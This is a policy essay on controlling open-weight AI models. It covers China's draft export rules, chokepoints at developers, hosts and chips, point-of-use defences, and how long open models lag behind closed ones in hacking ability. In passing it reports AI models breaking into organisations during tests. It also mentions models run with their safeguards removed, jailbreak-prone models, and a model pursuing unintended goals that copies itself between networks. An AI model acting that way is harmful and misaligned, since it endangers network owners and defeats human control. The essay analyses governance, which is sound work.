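Beijing was considering limits of its own in closed-door talks. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* dates the talks to June 2026 and reports that the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

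On 16 October, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export catalogue. The draft was open for public comment until 15 November. The existing catalogue, MOFCOM's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of a larger number.

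The thresholds for large models are in an annex. The magazine 南风窗 reports that a model is restricted if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten in ability. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from 财新, one of China's main business news outlets, confirms the 2 trillion figure and adds that companies will automatically get a licence when they release such models openly in future.

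The ministry's spokesperson explained how this would work in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview carried by the state broadcaster. For a restricted model, the treatment depends on how it leaves China:

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online, through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
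| As newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence may apply |
| On other servers abroad, as a local installation | Ordinary export licence |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting, confirms that China's draft includes a simplified licence for open-source releases and an exemption for online services. The draft regulates the transfer of the technology itself, not services in which the developer keeps control of the weights. This is almost the reverse of the American order of June 2026, which treated online access to two Claude models as an export.

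The parameter test probably matters more than the compute test. Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, is the same size and uses about 104 billion parameters for each token. By the usual rule, the pre-training needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP would be:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens

That is 160 trillion tokens, about ten times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A developer could avoid the parameter test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, which might be just as dangerous. The top-ten test is meant to catch such models, though a developer can't be certain of a model's ranking before releasing it. 南风窗 gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. Its weights are already public, so the draft would not apply to the existing version.

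An automatic licence does little to block releases, but it provides useful information. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer a listed technology to a foreign owner or license it for use abroad. They must name the recipient and destination and describe the technology and its purpose. They also have to decide for themselves whether the rule covers them. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that both companies have already registered. The report relies on Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, and neither company immediately replied to Reuters. The account's own post, republished under the name 玉渊谭天, adds that both then went ahead with open releases and foreign licensing, which would mean the process took less than a week.

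The draft also closes a loophole that would let a Chinese company move abroad with its technology, as the AI agent company Manus tried to do. Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered the companies to undo the purchase, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. Under the October announcement, a change to a foreign owner or controller has to be registered in advance.

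None of this sets a safety standard for open weights. Under the published terms, a developer can get the automatic licence without showing that its model is safe to publish. The draft does ban the export of some dangerous technologies, including AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and it restricts AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. It's unclear how officials would apply those entries to a general-purpose model that is good at both.

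### Which points could a rule reach?

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates are the developer, the download site, the company hosting the model, the businesses using it, and the chips it runs on.

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it holds every copy, so a rule for the developer can cover all of them. The EU's AI Act already uses this point of control to some extent. It exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but not for models with systemic risk, whose developers have the same duties whether or not the model is open-source.

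Requiring a licence to release open-weight models would not affect models that are already public or developers in other countries. An American licensing law would not have stopped the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The Chinese government could do more, since Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. An American law would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is hard to predict whether a court would extend that protection to weights, which no person writes or can read. Lawful users would have to wait longer for a model, and would not get it at all if the developer decided that a licence wasn't worth the trouble. Setting a high capability threshold would exempt most small projects.

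Hugging Face is the main place to find open models, and as an American company it would have to obey an American order to remove one. Removal would stop people who look no further, but not anyone determined to find the model. In 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum as a torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model kept circulating. The French company Mistral has since used torrents to publish its own models, and Alibaba runs a large download site in China, where an American order has no force.

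Removal also hurts people with good reasons to use the model. Software that downloads it automatically breaks, researchers lose the standard copy they compare results against, and users lose the page where the developer posts warnings and corrected versions. Removal does much less harm if the site takes down only versions altered to comply with harmful requests. Some safety researchers use these too, but a site could give access to those who apply.

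Users of the largest open models mostly access them through cloud hosting companies, which have much of the control that the developer gave up. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on open models and recommends that policymakers focus on the firms that provide access to them.

A duty on hosts to check customers and screen requests would cover a large share of ordinary use, and it could apply to any sufficiently capable model, whoever built it. It would miss hosts in other countries, private machines, and customers who rent bare chips and load the model themselves, because the cloud company does not see their requests. Some lawful customers would lose privacy if hosts had to keep records. A ban on hosting, or liability so broad that no host would take the risk, would harm them far more, because they would lose both the hosted models and the low prices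 that come from competition among hosts. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can offer a published model, and that this competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing.

**Business users.** The threats against Moonshot, an Entity List designation and Treasury sanctions, would have had different effects. An Entity List designation limits what Americans may supply to a company but doesn't by itself stop them from downloading its model. Treasury sanctions could go further by prohibiting most dealings with the company. They would probably affect the largest hosts most, because Kimi K3's licence requires those hosts, but not small ones, to have an agreement with Moonshot, which sanctions would make illegal. Governments can also take the simpler step of forbidding their own agencies and contractors to use particular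 models.

Such rules may be worth having to protect companies that obey the law. The Manhattan Institute cites American government tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. But the rules have no effect on a criminal who has a copy of a model, and officials would have to decide whether a ban on Kimi K3 also covers an American product fine-tuned from it.

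Uren cites Hugging Face's experience in July as a reason not to ban foreign open-weight models. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models. Their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands and the hosts couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own hardware, so its data never left its machines. The model went through more than 17,000 recorded events, and Hugging Face said the job took hours instead of the usual days.

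Controls on chips can slow the training of the next Kimi model, but they do little to limit the use of existing copies of Kimi K3. The November 2026 export rule applies to data centres that rent Chinese companies the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Kimi K3 runs on 24, about a thirtieth of that. A threshold low enough to cover 24 chips would also cover many universities and small companies, and it would still miss the smaller open models that run on a laptop. Chinese hardware is also becoming an alternative. Feng reports that Alibaba's cloud business and a platform using Huawei's Ascend 910C chips could both run Kimi K3 by the time the weights came out.

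Of the five points, I think only the developer and the host are places where a rule could do much about misuse without imposing too great a burden, and rules at each would address different problems.

Testing models before release can keep the most dangerous ones private, and hosts can catch some misuse of released models by checking their customers.

### Restriction or a safe harbour?

The case for restricting open releases rests on how quickly they catch up with the best closed models. Uren cites a July report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, depending on the measure. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to its first partners on 26 June. If the gap holds, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between late October 2026 and late January 2027, and somebody would soon remove its safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models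 that broke into Hugging Face. Uren doubts that Beijing will tolerate such releases for long, and suspects that highly capable open models will soon stop appearing so often.

Opponents reply that a country acting alone mostly restricts itself. One Just Security article argues that closing American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Another adds that export controls would force developers to check who their users are, which defeats the purpose of open access, and would do little about domestic misuse. It recommends judging open models one by one. That seems sensible, since a blanket rule would treat a small translation model the same as Kimi K3, but case-by-case review requires evaluators who can keep up with releases.

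Leading American AI companies want Congress to give them a safe harbour from antitrust liability so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes that Congress grant it only to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Developers who now choose Chinese models could then plan to use American ones instead.

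The proposal puts a safety check at the one point where it can cover every copy. An American model published a year after its closed equivalent would also add little danger if Chinese companies had already published something as strong. But a schedule pressures evaluators to approve a model when the date arrives, and nobody can reverse a mistaken approval. Congress would also have to define "capable", or a company could meet its commitment by releasing a model that nobody wants. A company that values secrecy more than cooperation can decline the offer.

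Countries without a leading developer have the most to lose from either government's decisions. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the money to build a frontier model, as the first of the Just Security articles points out, so they will adapt open ones to their own languages and laws. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes anxiety among foreign start-ups and research institutions that depend on Chinese models, and concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply, though it isn't doing so.

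Existing copies of Chinese open-weight models would keep working whatever Beijing decided, but their users could lose access to the next version and its security fixes. A model that nobody updates becomes less useful within a year or so. China's commerce ministry has promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. For a country outside that group, access to future Chinese models may depend partly on its relations with Beijing, much as access to American hosted models already depends on Washington.

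## What can be done at the point of use?

Copies of a published model keep working whatever a government later decides about its developer. Some researchers would therefore put more effort into governing how people use AI and protecting the possible targets of attacks that use it. A medical regulator can set rules for hospitals that run an open-weight model, and a company can fix flaws in its software before an attacker uses such a model to exploit them.

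Much of the case for control at the point of use is that harm depends on context. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a model often lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the email is an advertisement or an attempt to steal a password. The company that receives the email is better placed to stop it, because it can check the sender and scan the links. Accidents depend on context too. A commercial tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms, a problem that measuring the compute used to train it would not have revealed.

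Most of these settings also have laws and regulators already. Hospitals, banks and airlines answer to officials who know what harm a mistake can do in their field, which a new AI regulator would have to learn. And defences work whichever model the attacker has. Once a company has fixed a software flaw, nobody can exploit it, whether they use a jailbroken Claude, a private copy of Kimi K3 or no AI at all.

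In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan founded STABL, a non-profit research group, with Rishi Bommasani. Their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), sorts views of AI by whether people take its transformative potential seriously and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They write that many AI executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI progress as the main way to keep society safe. Others take only the bottlenecks seriously and want to protect existing institutions from change. STABL takes both seriously, expecting capabilities to keep improving quickly but thinking that the pace of social transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

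Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favour "a broad portfolio of defenses" that goes beyond alignment (making models behave as intended) and non-proliferation (keeping dangerous models from spreading). They call resilience the most neglected part of that portfolio today. They accept slowing things down, which they say can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, as with resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and bans on legal advice from AI. Regulating use can cause such harms, and a cautious regulator in each sector could add many more.

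### The instruments

| Instrument | How it works | What someone has to know about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | People harmed by an AI system sue the company that supplied or used it | For negligence, what the company knew or should have known; for strict liability, mainly that the system caused the harm |
| Sector rules | A medical, financial or transport regulator sets conditions for AI in its field | How well this version does this job in this setting |
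| Incident reporting | Companies and users report accidents and misuse to an authority | Which model and version was involved, and what it did |
| Screening of DNA orders | Sellers of made-to-order DNA check the sequence and the customer | Very little, apart from what AI design tools can disguise |
| Faster software repair | Companies find flaws and install fixes sooner | How fast attackers' models can find and exploit a flaw |
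| Inference oversight | Cloud firms and hosts check who is running models on a large scale | Who is running it, how much and, ideally, which model |

None of these measures requires knowing how much compute went into training. Liability works even without a regulator, but it deters only people who can pay. A company worth $1 billion that might cause $100 billion of damage can lose at most a hundredth of that, so it has too little reason to be careful unless the law makes it buy insurance. Liability does even less to deter a criminal using an open-weight model.

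Incident reports let a regulator see that the same fault has appeared in twenty hospitals, even if each hospital has seen it only once. But an incident can be reported only if somebody notices it, and at least two of the organisations that Claude models broke into during testing in 2026 had not noticed.

Screening DNA orders protects against a biological attack at a step where the attacker needs a physical product. The seller compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and a person reviews any close match. This works even if the buyer got the idea from a model nobody knew about. It works less well if some sellers don't screen, or if an AI tool has redesigned a toxin so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. Sellers need to keep track of what the best biological design tools can do and update their screening software to match.

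Software repair has become more urgent, and writing a fix quickly is not enough if users wait weeks to get it. An open-source project usually publishes the code for a fix before most users receive the update, and attackers can study that code to learn what was wrong. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each.

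Organisations also need to prepare for failures of the AI they use themselves. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than its operators can guard against the risks. A water company that can still run its pumps by hand has some protection against a faulty or hostile model.

### Overseeing inference

Inference oversight is the closest of these instruments to the controls on chips and training. *Beyond Training* lists twenty ways to do it, grouped into monitoring what models are doing, verifying what operators claim, and enforcing rules. Large commercial providers already use the technology behind fifteen of them, though often not in a form that would satisfy a regulator or stop a determined opponent. These ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second person rated seven of the twenty, giving five the same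 rating and being slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

A cloud firm would find it harder to check customers who use its chips for inference than those who use them for training. A customer training a large model rents thousands of chips for months, while one running a model may send millions of small automated requests and can spread them over many accounts. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on privacy far more than adding up chip-hours.

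Most of these methods are also weak because they depend on an honest operator. *Beyond Training* distinguishes four parties that might cheat: the developer, the company hosting the model, the user, and anyone who fine-tunes the model or builds software around it. A host can lie about which model it is running. A fine-tuner can remove the model's refusals, though checks outside the model, such as account checks, may still work. None of the twenty methods is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

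A rough calculation shows what "large-scale" oversight would miss. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lets a model use up to 100 million tokens in one simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, at about 2 FLOP per parameter:

2 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

At the speed Meta got from its H100s in training, that takes one chip about 14 hours. The 24 chips needed to hold the model could run 1,000 such attempts in 25 days. Inference usually runs less efficiently than training, so it might take several times longer, but 24 chips is still a small order for a cloud firm. Inference oversight is more likely to catch someone running tens of thousands of AI agents at once.

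### Two objections and a reply

Sastry and colleagues expect any system for governing advanced AI to include rules on deployment, as regulation of most other products does. But they give two reasons why such rules alone would not be enough against the most severe harms.

One difficulty with control at the point of use is that a regulator can't reliably find every copy of a model in use. Running a single copy takes relatively little computing power, and people can pass copies on or steal them. The thieves may be criminals or foreign states, who are hard to monitor and have less to fear from legal penalties.

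The harm a system does can also be out of proportion to how widely it is used. A regulator with limited staff would probably watch the most widely used systems and those in sensitive places, such as power stations. But one person could privately use a model to design a pathogen or a computer virus that could spread around the world. Sastry and colleagues add that a model pursuing unintended goals might copy itself from one network to another, and that this could begin inside an AI company before anyone outside had used the model.

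Supporters of resilience can answer much of the first objection, because several of their defences work without anyone finding the copy. For example, a DNA seller can refuse a dangerous order without knowing which model the customer used. The objection also applies to the alternatives, since rules on training can't take a model out of circulation.

They only partly answer the second. Backups and divided networks can limit how far a computer virus spreads, and ventilation, disease monitoring and faster vaccines can do the same for a pathogen. But these measures take years to build, and if they fail against a new pathogen, many people may die before anyone can improve them. I think there is a strong case for also acting before release to prevent harms of that kind.

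Kapoor and colleagues emphasise that organisations change slowly, but this slows defenders more than attackers. A hospital has to test an update before installing it on equipment that patients depend on, while a criminal can switch to a better model in an afternoon. Kapoor and colleagues also observe that AI has improved fastest at tasks whose results are easy to verify. Hacking is one of these tasks, because an attacker can easily tell whether an attack worked.

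Sastry and colleagues suggest a way to combine early controls with resilience. The computing needed for a dangerous ability falls over time, so the ability will eventually run on hardware that nobody can reasonably police. Before then, governments could give defenders a head start by directing some of the most powerful chips towards defence, for instance by subsidising inference for people who look for software flaws.

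### How long is the head start?

New abilities have usually appeared first in hosted models, whose developers can monitor accounts and block some misuse. The lag before an open-weight model catches up is the time defenders have to prepare. Recent estimates of this lag range from two to seven months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind the frontier.

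In October, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In December, Raschka (2026) found a much shorter lag on an index of general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

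The results probably differ mainly because the tests measured different things. Epoch AI also found a shorter lag, four months on average, when it measured general ability in the first part of 2026. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out. But when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested its hacking ability in July, it was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder.

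The estimated lag also depends on the date, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December, Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown from 64 days to 93. The lag is longer if only American open-weight models count. The best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. All the estimates compare public models, so they leave out stronger ones that developers keep to themselves.

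For someone defending a network, the most useful figure is how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models in hacking ability on the day its weights come out. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag was just under five months.

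Whether five months is enough depends on how fast an organisation repairs things. If it fixes half of its remaining weak systems in every period of a given length, then:

share still exposed = (1/2)^(lag ÷ time to fix half)

| Time to fix half | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 9% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

These repair times are invented, but they show who benefits from a longer lag. A software company that updates its products every few weeks could fix many of its weaknesses in three extra months, but a hospital or factory with old, hard-to-update machines would still have most of its weaknesses.

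Defenders can use the time only if they know about the danger and have access to the new model or to fixes made with it. AISI says that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on AISI's small test network. Two months later, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this advice to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such abilities away from attackers.

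### The test of autumn 2026

AISI noted in July that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had also encouraged organisations to get basic security right and to use AI in their defences.

Basic security measures, such as installing updates promptly and requiring more than a password to log in, help against attacks that use either open or hosted models. But they protect only the organisations that adopt them, and prompt updating doesn't help against a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

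Many critical software flaws were disclosed in October, including in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and share code. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reports that some people called the month "Black October" and saw it as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also mentions a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but considers it weak evidence of new harm because the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of hacks.

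The people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. Lambert takes this as a sign that the system was working, because more of them were trying to repair the internet. He expects the number of flaws to take a long time to level off. If he is right, defenders are using the head start, but there may be too few of them to finish the work.

Good practice may also protect less well against the next generation of models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. However, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, which made the test easier.

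If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model could match this result between April and July 2027, counting from AISI's report on 1 December. The date could be earlier, because GPT-6 Astra was already in use in October. It could be much later, because AISI warned in July that past lags don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the biggest recent jumps in hacking ability.

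## How do controls on inputs, processes and outputs compare?

Judging by how far open-weight models have lagged in the past, one could match the hacking ability of OpenAI's newest models as early as spring 2027. Governments therefore have to decide fairly soon how to divide their effort between controlling chips, developers and released models. The table compares how the three kinds of control usually work, though a particular law may do better or worse.

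| Test | Input controls | Process controls | Output controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| How early they act | Months or years before training | From the planning of a run until release | At release or afterwards |
| How precisely they hit dangerous systems | Poorly, because the same chips do harmless work | Poorly before training, fairly well once there is a model to test | Well for hosted models, whose actual use the host can see |
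| How easily people avoid them | By smuggling, renting abroad or training more efficiently | By failing to report a run, or reporting it falsely | With difficulty on a hosted service, easily with a private copy |
| Whether an overseer can undo an error | A refused sale, yes; a completed one, with difficulty | A needless pause, yes; a leaked secret, no | For a hosted model, mostly; for published weights, no |
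| Private information needed | Who has how many chips, and where | Trade secrets about training and testing | Test results, and sometimes users' identities and requests |
| Who bears the cost | Chip makers and restricted buyers | Mostly large developers | Developers, hosts and lawful users |

Earlier controls are usually less precise. Refusing a chip sale takes effect long before the buyer could train a dangerous model, but it also stops any harmless work the buyer had planned. An overseer who waits for test results can single out one model, but by then the developer's staff may already be using it.

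Input controls also weaken over time. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that training with more compute brings diminishing returns, so developers with little money and few chips may eventually have models close to the best. Sastry and colleagues agree that the compute needed for any given ability falls, but they expect the compute needed for the best model to keep rising as long as larger training runs produce enough improvement to justify them. If they are right, chip controls will limit the leading developers for longer than they will stop models from gaining a particular ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen.

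Restricting too much is generally easier to correct than restricting too little. A government that refuses a chip sale can approve it later, and Claude Fable 5 was available to the public again 19 days after the American government forced it offline in June 2026. But chips are hard to get back once a buyer has resold them, and published weights stay public.

### One model under each kind of control

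Take a hypothetical American developer that plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about a third more than Llama 3.1 405B took, five times the EU's threshold and half of California's and New York's. At the speed Meta achieved with its H100s:

5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 1.45 million chip-days

The developer rents 14,500 H100s for 100 days, which costs about $70 million at $2 an hour each. Testers then find that the model, without its safeguards, can give a novice real help with making a known pathogen. The developer may host the model behind filters or publish its weights. If the model is about the size of Llama, 16 H100s can run it.

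Suppose first that the overseer has only input controls: a register of chips and a duty on cloud firms to identify large customers. Before training, it would know that the company had rented 14,500 chips. It could cut off supply but would have no particular reason to, since the order equals only 1 per cent of the Colossus 2 data centre. It would not know during those 100 days whether the chips were training a model, and would never see the test results. If the developer hosted the model and someone else reported the danger, the overseer could tell the cloud firm to shut down the servers. If the developer published the weights, the overseer would miss almost everyone who ran them, because 16 chips are too few to stand out.

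An overseer with only process controls would learn much more. If the developer intends to sell in Europe, it has to notify the European Commission of the run. The California and New York laws would not apply, because the run is below their thresholds. If notified, the overseer could insist on good security before training starts and inspect the developer's records during the run. It would be among the first to hear about the pathogen result, and could order the developer to limit which staff use the model. But it would have no power over the release. If the developer hosted the model, the overseer would know about the danger but not who was asking the dangerous questions. It could do little more than warn the companies that sell made-to-order DNA if the developer published the weights.

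With output controls alone, the overseer would know nothing before or during training and would miss any internal use or theft in the months before release. At release, it could test the model and stop the developer from offering or publishing it. If its testers overlooked the pathogen ability and approved the release of a hosted model, the overseer could order the model withdrawn once the mistake was discovered, and the host's records might show who had exploited the ability. If the weights were open, the overseer could ask hosting companies to remove the model but couldn't delete private copies.

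An overseer with all three kinds of control would know which company had the chips, when the run began and what the tests found. It could require tight security during training and forbid publication, while allowing a hosted version with strict biology filters and identity checks. But it could still miss a theft, an ability that nobody tested for, or a similar model from another country. It would also have limited time before a new model with the same ability as this one could stay below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, that would take about 18 months. At a factor of 60 a year, the fastest published estimate, it would take less than five months.

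### Which stages existing rules cover

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that catalogues AI risks, concludes that current governance tends to favour controls at later stages over early intervention. It used a language model to classify about 1,000 laws, bills, standards and similar documents by which of six stages they cover, from "Plan and Design" to "Operate and Monitor". The documents mention risks most often in connection with deploying, operating and monitoring a system, and less often with collecting and processing data. They contain comparatively little about risks specific to frontier AI.

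The evidence is suggestive but rough. The documents come from AGORA, an archive kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). For CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents before choosing Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model sometimes counts a document as covering a risk merely because it uses governance language. Most of the documents are American proposals, many of which may never become law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative took its snapshot on 23 March 2026, before Trump's June order and China's draft export rules.

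The classification is also of little use for assessing input controls, because buying chips is not one of the six stages. American chip export controls are among the strictest binding rules on AI, but a count of documents gives them no extra weight. It is safer to conclude that lawmakers have written more about what can go wrong when people use AI than about how developers build it.

### Barnett's case for acting before training

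Barnett would instead emphasize governments' ability to prevent the training of a "catastrophically dangerous" model. His definition covers models that could cause a catastrophe, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and models that somebody could modify to do either.

One argument for controlling AI during training is that governments can find and monitor the large clusters it requires. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. If a developer trained a dangerous model anyway, governments would have to monitor every cluster big enough to run it, which is much harder.

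Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because a state couldn't prove to its rivals that it had destroyed every copy. Training spreads copies across many chips, and the developer saves versions along the way. Even with tamper-proof logs of the run, someone might recover the weights from physical side effects of the hardware, such as its power use. Barnett observes that this would be far easier for the developer than for an outsider.

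The claim about hardware is largely right for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, but the number of chips needed to do harm depends on the kind of harm. One copy may be enough to help someone make a pathogen, while automating a company's AI research would probably take many copies running at once. A thief with 16 chips could run one copy of the model, while the original cluster could run about 900. Monitoring large clusters would therefore still be useful after training.

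Barnett is also right that nobody can verify deletion well enough to satisfy a rival state, but a government dealing with a company on its own territory needs less certainty. If the company destroys every copy it knows of, the risk of theft falls even if a hidden copy remains. There is also some time to act while a model is on well-guarded servers, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew two models in one evening.

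The hardest part of the plan is choosing which runs to prohibit. Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A ban at 10²⁵ FLOP would have prevented the dangerous model in the example, but it would also have prevented every harmless model trained with that much compute, and it would still miss dangerous models trained with less.

Developers could also get around the ban through distributed training, which splits a large run among many small sites. Barnett suggests capping the total memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or relying on intelligence agencies. All of these would make monitoring more intrusive.

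Barnett would let people keep using existing models because he considers none of them catastrophically dangerous. That view is harder to defend now that, by METR's estimate, AI accounts for most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's model development. If this counts as substantial help towards building a dangerous model, some existing models already meet his definition of catastrophically dangerous, and by his reasoning someone should monitor how their developers use them.

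### Which failures are permanent?

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and sorts them by how hard each would be to reverse:

| Difficulty of reversal | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; a new method or longer reasoning makes training thresholds useless; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, releases one, or releases a model that can survive and spread on its own |
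| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; distributed training improves; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; relations between the major powers change |
| Reversible | States or companies defeat the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain too much political influence; states refuse inspection; nobody deters or punishes violations |

The ratings mostly depend on what would have to change. Once a better algorithm is widely known, nobody can withdraw it. Chips are physical objects, so governments could in principle find and collect them, though with great effort. A state that refuses inspectors can admit them later. Some of the ratings are debatable. For example, distributed training is rated "difficult", but companies publish their methods for it, and those are as hard to withdraw as any other algorithm.

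A reversible failure can also cause a permanent one. If a state defeats the monitors on its chips, inspectors may later repair them, but by then the state may have trained a dangerous model. Barnett identifies eight failures that could lead directly to such a model, and he considers two of them reversible. This risk is his main reason for acting early. He adds that nobody knows exactly where the points of no return are, so waiting for clear evidence may mean waiting too long.

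He wants governments to track chips, keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection, require developers to report their models' capabilities, and exchange information with rivals, but he does not ask for a halt now. He considers the present burden relatively small. That is plausible for reporting, which would be useful even if no government ever wanted a halt. His proposal to limit how freely small buyers can buy chips directly, and have them rent from cloud companies instead, makes the claim less plausible. Chips would be easier to find, but universities and hospitals would have to depend on a handful of firms.

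### Who gains power from control?

Five American companies already own most of the world's AI compute, so steering everyone else towards renting would strengthen them further. Ansari cites research on countries in the "Compute South", which are less well placed to shape how AI develops, and in the "Compute Desert", which have almost no prospect of influencing it through compute. Some governments object to proposed compute controls because they fear "AI protectionism" and American dominance.

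Spreading control among more parties can let any one of them block useful work, or demand something in return for allowing it. Sastry and colleagues describe a speculative system in which chips would start a large training run only after several parties had approved it, much as some nuclear weapons require more than one person to unlock them. This would prevent a developer from starting a dangerous run alone, but it would also give each of those parties a veto over useful runs.

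Licensing can protect companies that already have licences. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to require official approval of advanced models, quotes Sam Altman telling the US Senate that OpenAI supported licensing. A large company may well be sincere about safety and still benefit from a rule that newcomers struggle to meet. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, also asked for licensing, though he had no commercial interest in a model. Noah (2026) argues in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it.

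*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, doesn't have to involve corruption. Officials who need help understanding a training run will often get it from people who have done one. Fixed costs also favour big companies. A $5 million approval process would add 7 per cent to the cost of the $70 million run in the example, but only half a per cent to the cost of a $1 billion run.

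*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that rules tied to compute are a light burden because only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. The burden stays light only while the threshold rises with the size of the largest runs. The same paper suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on accepting oversight. This would give companies a strong incentive to cooperate, but it would also let whoever ran the scheme decide which companies could compete.

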